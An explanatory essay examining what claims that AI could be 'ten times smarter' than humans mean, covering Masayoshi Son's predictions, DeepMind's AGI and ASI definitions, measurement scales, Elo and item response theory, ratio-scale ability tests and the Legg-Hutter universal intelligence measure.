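# Could an AI System Be Ten Times Better than a Human? What the Claim Means and What Could Prevent It

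## What people mean by an AI ten times better than a human

A capability multiple is a claim that one system is a stated number of times as capable as another, as when an executive predicts artificial intelligence (AI) ten times smarter than a person. Such claims usually involve the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far above human level on virtually all of them. Whether any system could be ten times better than a human depends partly on technology and partly on what the phrase means, because speakers apply the number ten to different things and compare AI with different people.

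Masayoshi Son has made claims of this kind for almost a decade. He runs SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor and one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so he has a financial interest in them. In 2017 he told a telecoms conference that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's (Pressman, 2017). By October 2023 he was saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be ten times more intelligent than all humans combined (Reuters, 2023).

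In June 2024 Son told SoftBank's shareholders that AGI would probably be one to ten times smarter than humans and that ASI would be 10,000 times smarter than any human genius, Newsio (2024) reported. Ten was thus the top of a range for AGI that started at parity with people. SoftBank's annual report for the year applies the 10,000 figure to "humans" rather than geniuses, which is a different prediction if a genius is much smarter than an ordinary person. Son later explained the number to South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, by saying that the human brain exceeds a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000 and that people will be the fish, according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025). Some parts of a brain, such as neurons, can be counted, but it takes a further argument to get from a ratio of neurons to "10,000 times smarter".

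Son's most recent claim is smaller and has a much shorter timeline. In June 2026 he told CNBC that within a couple of years AI would be smarter than humans in 70 to 80 per cent of subjects, and that in those subjects it "may be 10 times smarter than average people" (Griffin, 2026, *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model*). Son calls the present stage "zebra AGI", meaning AI that is ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others, according to *OpenAI'in bir sonraki modeli yapay zeka tarafından tasarlanıyor*, a Turkish news report from DonanımHaber. Researchers call this a jagged profile. In the same month, Son's *CEO Message* (2026) described ASI to investors without giving a multiple, and added that cognitive capability alone should not define it.

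The obvious objection to all these figures is that intelligence has no natural unit. "Ten times smarter" implies that the average adult has some amount of intelligence and that a machine could have ten times as much, but nobody knows what that amount would measure. It is easy to compare a person and a machine on the errors they make over a list of tasks, or on the time or money each task takes. But a single figure for intelligence drawn from such comparisons depends on which tasks are on the list. The machine wins by a factor of millions if the list is mostly long division, but may lose if it is mostly household repairs.

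People often use "ten times better" loosely. Software companies, for example, call someone a "10x engineer" if she gets far more done than her colleagues, without supposing that she has ten times their intelligence. The term describes output, which an employer can at least try to count, so its use doesn't support a claim that an AI is ten times more intelligent than a human.

### Five readings of the multiple

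"Ten times better" can mean that a system is faster, has more copies, makes fewer errors, solves harder problems, or produces more. To see how these differ, suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to check a long contract and misses 5 of every 100 faulty clauses.

A system ten times faster does the same check in one hour and misses the same 5 clauses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case "speed superintelligence", which he defines as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.

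Ten copies of a system that works at the lawyer's pace get through ten contracts in ten hours. This is as good as a tenfold gain in speed for a law firm with a backlog, but worth much less to a client with one urgent contract, unless the copies can divide the document between them. Bostrom uses the term collective superintelligence for a large number of lesser intellects organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. To meet that definition, the copies must work well together as well as be numerous. Copies are easier to add than lawyers, who need years of law school. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that an operator can copy a program along with everything it has learned, and can halt and restart the copies at will.

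Now suppose that the system still takes ten hours but overlooks only 0.5 faulty clauses in every 100. It makes a tenth of the errors, but the share of faulty clauses it catches has risen from 95 to 99.5 per cent, an improvement of less than 5 per cent. Both descriptions are correct, so an advertiser could cite the first and a sceptic the second.

In the reading about harder problems, the AI does work that the lawyer could not do in any number of hours, such as finding a way to restructure a deal that no lawyer would ever think of. Bostrom called such a system a quality superintelligence, meaning one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality. He compared its advantage to the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with ten times as long to think, or with nine other chimpanzees to help, still could not draft a contract. Son's goldfish comparison also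 fits this reading. "Ten times" is hardest to define here, because there is no agreed way to say that one problem is ten times harder than another.

The last meaning is ten times the output, such as ten times as many contracts checked in a month or ten times the fees. Employers and economists care most about this meaning, and it is the easiest to state in money. But output depends on much besides the system. If the system checks a contract in an hour but the client takes a week to answer questions, the firm gains little.

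Son has not said which of the five he means. His talk of fish and geniuses suggests he means the ability to solve harder problems, but much of today's software looks superhuman because of speed and number. Someone can accept that an AI is ten times faster than a human without accepting that it can solve problems beyond human reach.

### What developers can multiply

Engineers can increase the ingredients of a language model, but they can't directly turn up its intelligence. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and the training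 procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

After training, an operator can still get better answers from a model by increasing test-time compute, which is the computing power the model uses while it works on a question. The model can reason for longer, or make many separate attempts from which the operator keeps the best. An advantage under one of the five readings can therefore be partly converted into an advantage under another. For example, a system ten times faster than a person can use nine-tenths of its time for checks and second attempts, which makes it more accurate and sometimes lets it solve a problem it failed to solve on its first attempt. Extra attempts are of little use when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

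Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, the same machines provide three times as much effective compute. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which they consider conservative. Engineers can roughly measure this growth, but effective compute is an input to AI systems rather than a measure of their ability. Ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or it might rise by only a small, fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor. The researchers leave open which pattern will hold.

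Researchers test what a model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks solved, so no system, however able, can score ten times as high as a person who solves more than 10 per cent.

### The human baseline

The meaning of "ten times better" also depends on who the AI is compared with. Son alone has used the average person, humans in general, the greatest genius and all of humanity combined. The same multiple can be a modest claim or an extravagant one, depending on which of these is the baseline.

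Ten times better than the average adult is often a low bar. Suppose a professional translator produces ten times as much usable text in a day as an average adult who learned the language at school. A system ten times better than that adult would only equal one translator. In other fields, such as proving theorems in advanced mathematics, the average adult scores zero, so ten times the average is also zero. Son's 2026 remark about "average people" could therefore come true in many subjects through systems that only match a competent specialist. A single system that matched specialists in 70 per cent of subjects would still be remarkable, because no person has that breadth, but describing it as "ten times" better would add little.

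An expert baseline is stricter, but the speaker still has to choose between a typical member of the profession and the best one alive. A team baseline is harder to define because a team can divide the work and draw on knowledge that no single member has, but it loses time to meetings and misunderstandings, and on some tasks one gifted person does better than a group. Genewein and colleagues settle this by defining their human collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of ideal size.

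The comparison also depends on which tools the human can use. An accountant can do more with a spreadsheet than with a pencil, and in 2026 she may well have an AI system too. If she can hand the whole task to the system she is being compared with, the two together do about as well as the system alone, and the multiple falls to roughly one, no matter how good the system is. Anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with people has to rule out this case.

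### Google DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues' definitions are among the few that specify the baseline in detail. They define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. A single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues chose large groups as the comparison partly to avoid having to draw a line between one such system and a group of systems.

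They require an ASI to at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. It must also perform the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". They compare each group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 experts would put 200,000 working years into each problem, and the ASI would have to produce something better in about one calendar year.

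The definition specifies a date because people become more capable as their technology, textbooks and education improve. Without a date, the human standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task, so no system would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts could not build an ASI in ten years with 2010 technology. There is some historical support for this judgement, since the world's AI researchers had not built one by 2020, even though their tools had improved every year since 2010.

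The authors considered but rejected a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as ASI once it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. This test sets a higher bar than their own definition, perhaps a much higher one if people can greatly extend their abilities with AI. They also thought the test could mislead, because people would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile, even when they could add no further thinking to its work. Their definitions leave a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would fall somewhere in the middle, though they grant that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence.

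The definition uses numbers similar to Son's, but for different purposes. The ten is a ratio of times, which a clock can measure. The tens of thousands refers to the number of experts, and the definition doesn't require the system to be that many times smarter than any one of them. The system only has to beat them, so a judge needs to know which result is better, but not how many times better. The practical weakness is that nobody will ever assemble 20,000 experts, coordinate them perfectly, take away every tool made since 2010 and wait ten years for their answer, so any verdict that a real system has passed would depend on an estimate of what those people could have done.

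## When one ability can be called ten times another

One system can be called ten times better than another only if it makes sense to divide one score by the other, and for most scores it doesn't. In 1946, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens set out which comparisons each type of scale supports. Designers of AI tests still use his types, including Hernández-Orallo (2026) in *Artificiality's First Exam*.

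Stevens distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales, as well as numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts. Each type of scale allows certain changes to its numbers that lose none of the information they record. For example, weights can be converted from grams to ounces. A statement about the numbers is meaningful only if it stays true after every allowed change.

| Scale | Permitted change | Statement that survives | Example |
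|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | A is better than B | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | A is ten times B | Length, time, money |

Temperature shows how the test works. The Celsius reading on a 20°C day is ten times the reading on a 2°C day, but in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 35.6 degrees, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio changes because both scales put zero at an arbitrary point. Scales that start at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, all give the same ratio. The warmer day is 1.07 times as hot in kelvin and in rankine, even though rankine uses smaller degrees.

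*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from facts about systems to numbers. If the facts only tell us which systems are at least as capable as which others, the numbers only have to be in the right order, so 1, 2 and 3 serve as well as 1, 10 and 1,000. A ratio has to correspond to some further fact. For length, that fact is that ten one-metre rods laid end to end match a ten-metre rod. Nobody knows of a way to combine ten average minds into one that is ten times as intelligent. Perrier complains that researchers who evaluate AI rarely deal with such questions, and that many of their results therefore can't be compared.

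### IQ scores record rank

An IQ score shows where a person ranks in a population. Test designers assign scores to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About one person in six scores above 115, and about one in 44 above 130. An IQ of zero would mean being 6.7 standard deviations below average, rather than having no intelligence.

The designers could just as well have chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Someone with an IQ of 150 would then score 833, and someone with an IQ of 75 would score 333. The first person's score is twice the second's on the usual scale and 2.5 times the second's on the alternative scale, although nothing about either person has changed.

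Ten times the average IQ would be 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 10<sup>784</sup> would score that high. The highest scorer among the roughly eight billion people alive should have an IQ of about 195, so researchers have no population they could study to establish what a score of 1,000 looks like or how it differs from 900.

One way to give an AI an IQ is to work out how rare a person with the same test results would be. A system that matches a result only one person in eight million can achieve would get an IQ of about 177. This method doesn't work for a system that outperforms everyone, as a superintelligence would.

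### The same gap gives several multiples

Successes, errors and odds of success each have a true zero, so ratios of each are meaningful. Suppose one system answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and another answers 90 per cent. The better system has 1.1 times as many successes and a tenth as many errors. Its odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 99 to 1 rather than 9 to 1, or 11 times as high. All three ratios are correct, but people disagree about which of these quantities, if any, should be called ability.

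Games allow a more direct comparison because the players compete against each other. Statisticians often describe contests with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Chess players and AI researchers usually report Elo ratings instead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an earlier chess rating system. With these constants, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or ten wins in every eleven games if we ignore draws.

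Dividing one Elo rating by another gives a meaningless number, because Elo predictions depend only on the difference between ratings. A player rated 2,800 is favored over one rated 1,400 by odds of about 3,200 to 1, which doesn't make the first player twice as good. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, every prediction would stay the same, but the ratio between these two ratings would fall from 2 to about 1.6.

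The underlying strengths can be divided, so "ten times as strong" at chess has an exact meaning, which is odds of 10 to 1 in a single game. The multiple is larger if the same two players meet in a longer match, even though neither has improved. In a best-of-three match, the stronger player wins the first two games 82.6 per cent of the time, and another 15 per cent of the time she splits the first two and wins the third. Her chance of winning the match is therefore 97.7 per cent, which is odds of about 42 to 1. Over a best-of-five match the odds are about 152 to 1. A single game is not a natural unit for the comparison either, since it is itself a long series of moves in which small advantages accumulate.

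### Item response theory and the Epoch index

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, applies a similar idea to exams. Each question takes the place of an opponent, with a difficulty that plays the same role as the other player's rating. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, someone with ability *θ* facing a question of difficulty *b* succeeds with probability

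P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

which means that the odds of success are e<sup>θ − b</sup>. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and a person one point above it has a 73 per cent chance. Researchers start with a table of who solved what and estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. A common extension adds a second number for each question, its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

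A model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as a model with an ability of 1. If a researcher adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the two models have abilities of 12 and 11, but the predictions don't change because they depend only on differences. No test result could show which set of numbers is right. The difference between the two models is still one point, which under the Rasch model means that the first model's odds of success on any question are about 2.7 times the second's.

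A multiple based on successes also depends heavily on the test. If the Rasch model holds for the two systems that scored 99 and 90 per cent, the stronger system's odds of success are always 11 times the weaker's. On a harder test where the weaker system gets 10 per cent, the stronger gets 55 per cent, or 5.5 times as many successes. If the test is so hard that the weaker gets 1 per cent, the stronger gets 10 per cent. A developer could therefore advertise the stronger system as ten times as successful just by choosing hard enough questions.

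Some researchers doubt that even the gaps between abilities mean much. Hernández-Orallo reports an objection that goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord: any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model, as long as the formula changes to match, so the scale only ranks abilities. Others reply that it is meaningful to say one student's odds on a class of questions are twice another's. Both positions seem defensible. Anyone can check a claim about odds by counting right and wrong answers, but the count doesn't show that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

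The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies item response theory to a large table of AI models and benchmarks, treating each benchmark, rather than each question, as an item. Because easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, the index can continue to rise after the best models have reached the top of an older test. The difference between 150 and 140 can be compared with the difference between 140 and 130. But a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is one and a half times as capable as a model at 100, because Epoch could add 1,000 to every value on the scale without changing any prediction.

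Changing which models and benchmarks are in the table can also change all of the estimates. Hernández-Orallo points out that the method also can't give the difficulty of a question that nobody has yet answered, a limit that matters more for systems above human level.

### Growth can be linear on one scale and exponential on another

The choice of scale also affects claims about how fast AI is improving. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, wrote his paper about intelligence explosions, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. To model this with equations, he needed a number for capability. But he found that researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and that even if they agreed on how to rank every system, they would still have to decide what number to give each rank.

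Ord uses chess as an example. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its progress is linear in Elo, but its odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength rise tenfold every four years, which is exponential growth. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess, where AI is supposedly improving only linearly, with other fields where it improves faster. He replies that chess programs could equally be described as improving exponentially. The contrast may come entirely from the habit of reporting chess progress in Elo, which is a logarithmic scale.

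Even whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale. If a score grows as the tenth power of time, it rises faster each year, but its logarithm rises more slowly each year. An upward-curving chart is therefore weak evidence of acceleration unless there is a reason to prefer the scale on its vertical axis.

Ord found one property that survives many changes of scale, which is whether a quantity goes to infinity by some fixed date. If a number goes to infinity, its logarithm does so on the same date. The property does not survive when one of the two measures has a ceiling. If a machine stops making mistakes altogether, its mean time between failures, a common engineering measure, becomes infinite, while its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent. Ord says that the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, behaves somewhat like mean time between failures. A flawless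 system would have infinitely better odds of answering correctly than a person who gets 90 per cent of answers right, but would give only 1.1 times as many correct answers. It might also lack abilities that the test didn't cover.

### Attempts to build a ratio scale

Researchers have tried to design scales of ability with a true zero, so that ratios would be meaningful. Hernández-Orallo has worked on three of these attempts, each with the zero in a different place.

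*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets the zero point at tasks that make no demand on an ability. Its 18 rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge, and features such as the volume of work in a question. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 4, plus a top category for 5 and above. In one example, a puzzle from child psychology, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. This may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning, because it involves no numbers.

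A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on them and worked out each model's ability from how its success rate fell as the demand level rose. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The levels also predicted whether a model would succeed on an individual question, and on unfamiliar benchmarks these predictions were better than those from methods that used no rubrics.

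The unit is one level, and the weakest assumption is that the levels are evenly spaced. A careful rubric can give readers good reason to accept that level 4 is harder than level 2, but it can't make level 4 twice as hard. Good predictions don't show that the spacing is even, because a predictor can learn from levels that only rank the questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubrics as designed so that doubling the demand halves the logarithm of the odds of success. Taken literally, that rule can't hold over the whole scale. With each doubling, odds of 16 to 1 would fall to 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, then about 1.4 to 1, and would never get worse than even, but models fail very hard questions most of the time.

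Romero and colleagues wanted to replace this rule of thumb with levels based on the world's population. Their zero is a question that everybody in the world would answer correctly. If a fraction *p* of humanity would succeed, the question's level is

L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

where *B* is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, so ratios between levels survive, as a ratio scale requires.

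The meaning of those ratios is less clear. Level 4 is twice level 2, but the people who can answer a level 4 question are a hundred times rarer. Ten times level 1 is level 10, but only one person in ten billion could answer a level 10 question, and there aren't that many people. The levels therefore run out at about the same point as IQ scores, which also run out because there are too few people.

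Romero and colleagues used questions with published human success rates from sources that include PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests, and UK Biobank, a large British health study. None of these samples represents the world's population, so the researchers gave a language model each question, the observed success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and asked it to estimate the worldwide success rate, allowing for differences such as age, schooling and language. They checked the method by having it predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best version made small errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. On the resulting scales, current AI is stronger relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

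The weakest step is extrapolating from test-takers to all of humanity. The checks cover only people who sat the tests, and no worldwide sample exists for checking the final estimates. School tests are also unlikely to contain many questions that only one person in 100,000 can answer, so the top of the scale, which matters most for comparisons with superhuman systems, is probably based on the least human data.

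Hernández-Orallo's latest test, C-test ONE, does not rely on human populations. Its questions are sequences to continue, and a question's difficulty depends on how much help a small language model needs to continue the sequence correctly. He measures the size of a hint in bits, adding one bit each time the probability that a language model assigns to the hint's text halves, so a hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a size of ten bits. The difficulty is the size of the smallest hint that works, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes on the way to its answer. This is a version of a quantity defined by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It is roughly the logarithm of how long a systematic search for the answer would take, and at zero bits there would be nothing to search for.

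One sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The first 13 terms show only four tastes. Without a hint, the small model Qwen3-14B answered "sweet" instead of the fifth taste, umami. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it answered correctly. The hint counted for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens for another 10.2, for a total difficulty of 41.8 bits. Twelve AI models then tried the question three times each without the hint and got it right in 14 of 36 attempts.

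Each question has to pass strict checks. Hernández-Orallo rejects a sequence if another rule of similar complexity would continue it differently. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. A language model generated 151 candidates, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference. Across those 51, harder questions had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that success rates always fell as difficulty rose. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50 per cent. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch index, the ranking by ability and the Epoch ranking had a correlation of 0.76.

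The test includes some questions well beyond the level of current models, but not many. The fitted success rate of the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380. Ten questions lie in between, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts. That result is compatible with it being able to do the same for anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent of questions this hard.

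Hernández-Orallo also checked whether bits of ability behave like a ratio scale. If they do, switching to another reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor without adding a constant. Converting kelvin to rankine works this way, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds a constant. He repeated the measurements with two other small models as references. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, abilities were about 1.46 times as large. The added constants in all three comparisons were statistically indistinguishable from zero. He presents this as an empirical check on whether a ratio scale is possible, not as proof.

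Dividing the midpoints of his fitted curves gives actual multiples. The midpoint is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, which gives a multiple of 1.8. This multiple is reasonably stable, since the other two reference models put it between 1.9 and 2.0. Multiples over very weak models are much less stable, because when the weaker model's ability is close to zero, an error of a few bits can double or halve the result. GPT-5.6 Sol has about 17 times the ability of the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B when Qwen3-14B is the reference, but only about 9 times when Qwen3-8B is.

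The assumption most open to challenge is that bits are the right measure of ability. Bits are a logarithmic scale, like Elo points, so the 73-bit gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a ratio of 1.8 in bits but about 10<sup>22</sup> in search length. The test also covers only sequences, mostly drawn from English-language and Western culture. Its difficulty values are upper limits, because there may be an untried hint that takes fewer bits.

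No human has taken the test either, so there is no human score to divide by yet. The hardest question has a difficulty of 380 bits, so the current test could confirm a tenfold advantage only over someone whose ability was below about 38 bits, which is less than the difficulty of the question about stars, tastes and days.

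## Whether general intelligence is one quantity

Continuing a sequence of symbols is only one kind of task. Calling a system ten times as intelligent as a person in general requires combining its results on proofs, conversation, driving and everything else into a single number. The most ambitious attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It includes every task that a computer could simulate, rather than a selection.

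### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start with an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the agent does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, guessing one is right in 18 per cent of rounds and guessing two in 81 per cent. An intelligent agent notices after a few rounds that two is the better guess and switches to it.

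An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each additional bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

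There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests give marks only for 10, even though the data can't rule out 58.

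The measure gives higher scores to systems that do well in a wide range of environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, even though it would lose to Deep Blue at chess.

Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones higher starting probabilities. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted the observation badly. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan across the remaining hypotheses and takes the first step of the best plan. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every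 environment. Even if one could, the planning would be infeasible.

AIXI has the highest average score across environments, but a less capable agent can beat it in some of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who offers a player twenty banknotes, one at a time. The player receives each note by saying yes, but is shot for saying yes to the thirteenth. A player that hasn't learned that saying yes earns money might say no to the thirteenth note and survive.

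AIXI also starts with no experience. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, point out that it should therefore be compared with a training method, not a finished language model. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data. The same problem affects comparisons with people, because an adult has had decades of training.

### A ceiling on the multiple

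No agent can score more than 1, because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1 and so do the weights. If people already score more than a tenth of the maximum, nothing can score ten times as high as they do. The same is true of percentage scores on a benchmark.

Nobody knows how people would score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but they find it hard to say what would happen in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and most computable environments look nothing like the physical world, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

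This ceiling is less informative than it looks, because a score of zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest scorer is a version of AIXI that tries to minimise its reward. To avoid every reward, it has to understand its environment as well as AIXI does. An agent that acts at random is a better candidate for zero intelligence. Leike and Hutter describe a natural choice of weights that gives this agent a score of one half, so no agent could score twice as high as random behaviour.

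We could instead measure how far each agent scores above the random one. Suppose that the random agent scores 0.50, people score 0.52 and AIXI scores 0.90. AIXI's score is 1.7 times the human score, but its advantage over the random agent is 20 times the human advantage. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a precise definition of general intelligence doesn't give a multiple until we decide where zero is.

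### Three objections to the measure

The most practical objection is that nobody can calculate the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be useful without being a test. The mathematical definition of a random sequence is also uncomputable, so statisticians test for randomness by checking sequences for many particular kinds of pattern. Likewise, a tester could generate many environments at random, run an agent in each, and weight the results by the length of each environment's program. The hint-based difficulty scores in C-test ONE are based on a related idea, Levin's quantity, which can be computed because it counts running time as well as program length.

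More seriously, the score depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if the machine was simple. But each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a change of 100 bits would change the weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

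Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can reverse the results. In one construction, almost all of the weight goes to an environment where the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever or to no reward for ever. If that weight is 99.9 per cent, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001. Two agents that differ only in their first move could therefore have scores that differ by a factor of more than 999.

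They also found a way to make AIXI behave stupidly. For any computable course of action, such as doing nothing, they can choose a reference machine that makes AIXI treat it as very likely that any departure from that course will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps doing nothing as long as this brings in a little reward, so it never discovers that the prediction is wrong. This version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference machine. An agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine used for the measurement is chosen to favor it.

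Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that excludes them. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short program, but this moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. Another was to find the machines that others can most easily imitate on average, but that average turned out not to exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that extra exploration can ease the problem. Exploration improves the agent, but the score would still depend on the machine used to calculate it.

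The third objection is that the measure averages over environments nobody cares about. Those described by the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the total, so a system could make enormous advances in medicine or law and barely change its score. Some critics also reject the reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to decide how much each one counts.

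Genewein and colleagues respond to all three objections. They point to algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although the simplest ones need very rapid increases in computing power to improve steadily. They accept that the reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. To address the objection about irrelevant worlds, they suggest either limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest" or giving such tasks more weight, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They say they use the score as formal support for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum and that a system can be far above the human level, rather than as a literal measure.

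These replies work for that purpose, but they don't justify the claim that a system is ten times better than a human, because the score depends on which tasks people choose as interesting as well as on the system's ability.

### Learning from a tenth of the experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the idea as the ability to acquire new competencies from minimal experience. On this view, a chess program that needed millions of games to become strong would be less intelligent than a child who got equally good after a few thousand.

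If a person needs 500 hours of practice to reach some standard and a machine needs 50, the machine learns ten times as efficiently. The ratio is meaningful because experience has a true zero, but it applies only to one skill and one standard. The same machine might need more practice than a person to reach a higher standard. It might also start with most of the knowledge the task requires, as a language model trained on every published chess book would when learning to play chess.

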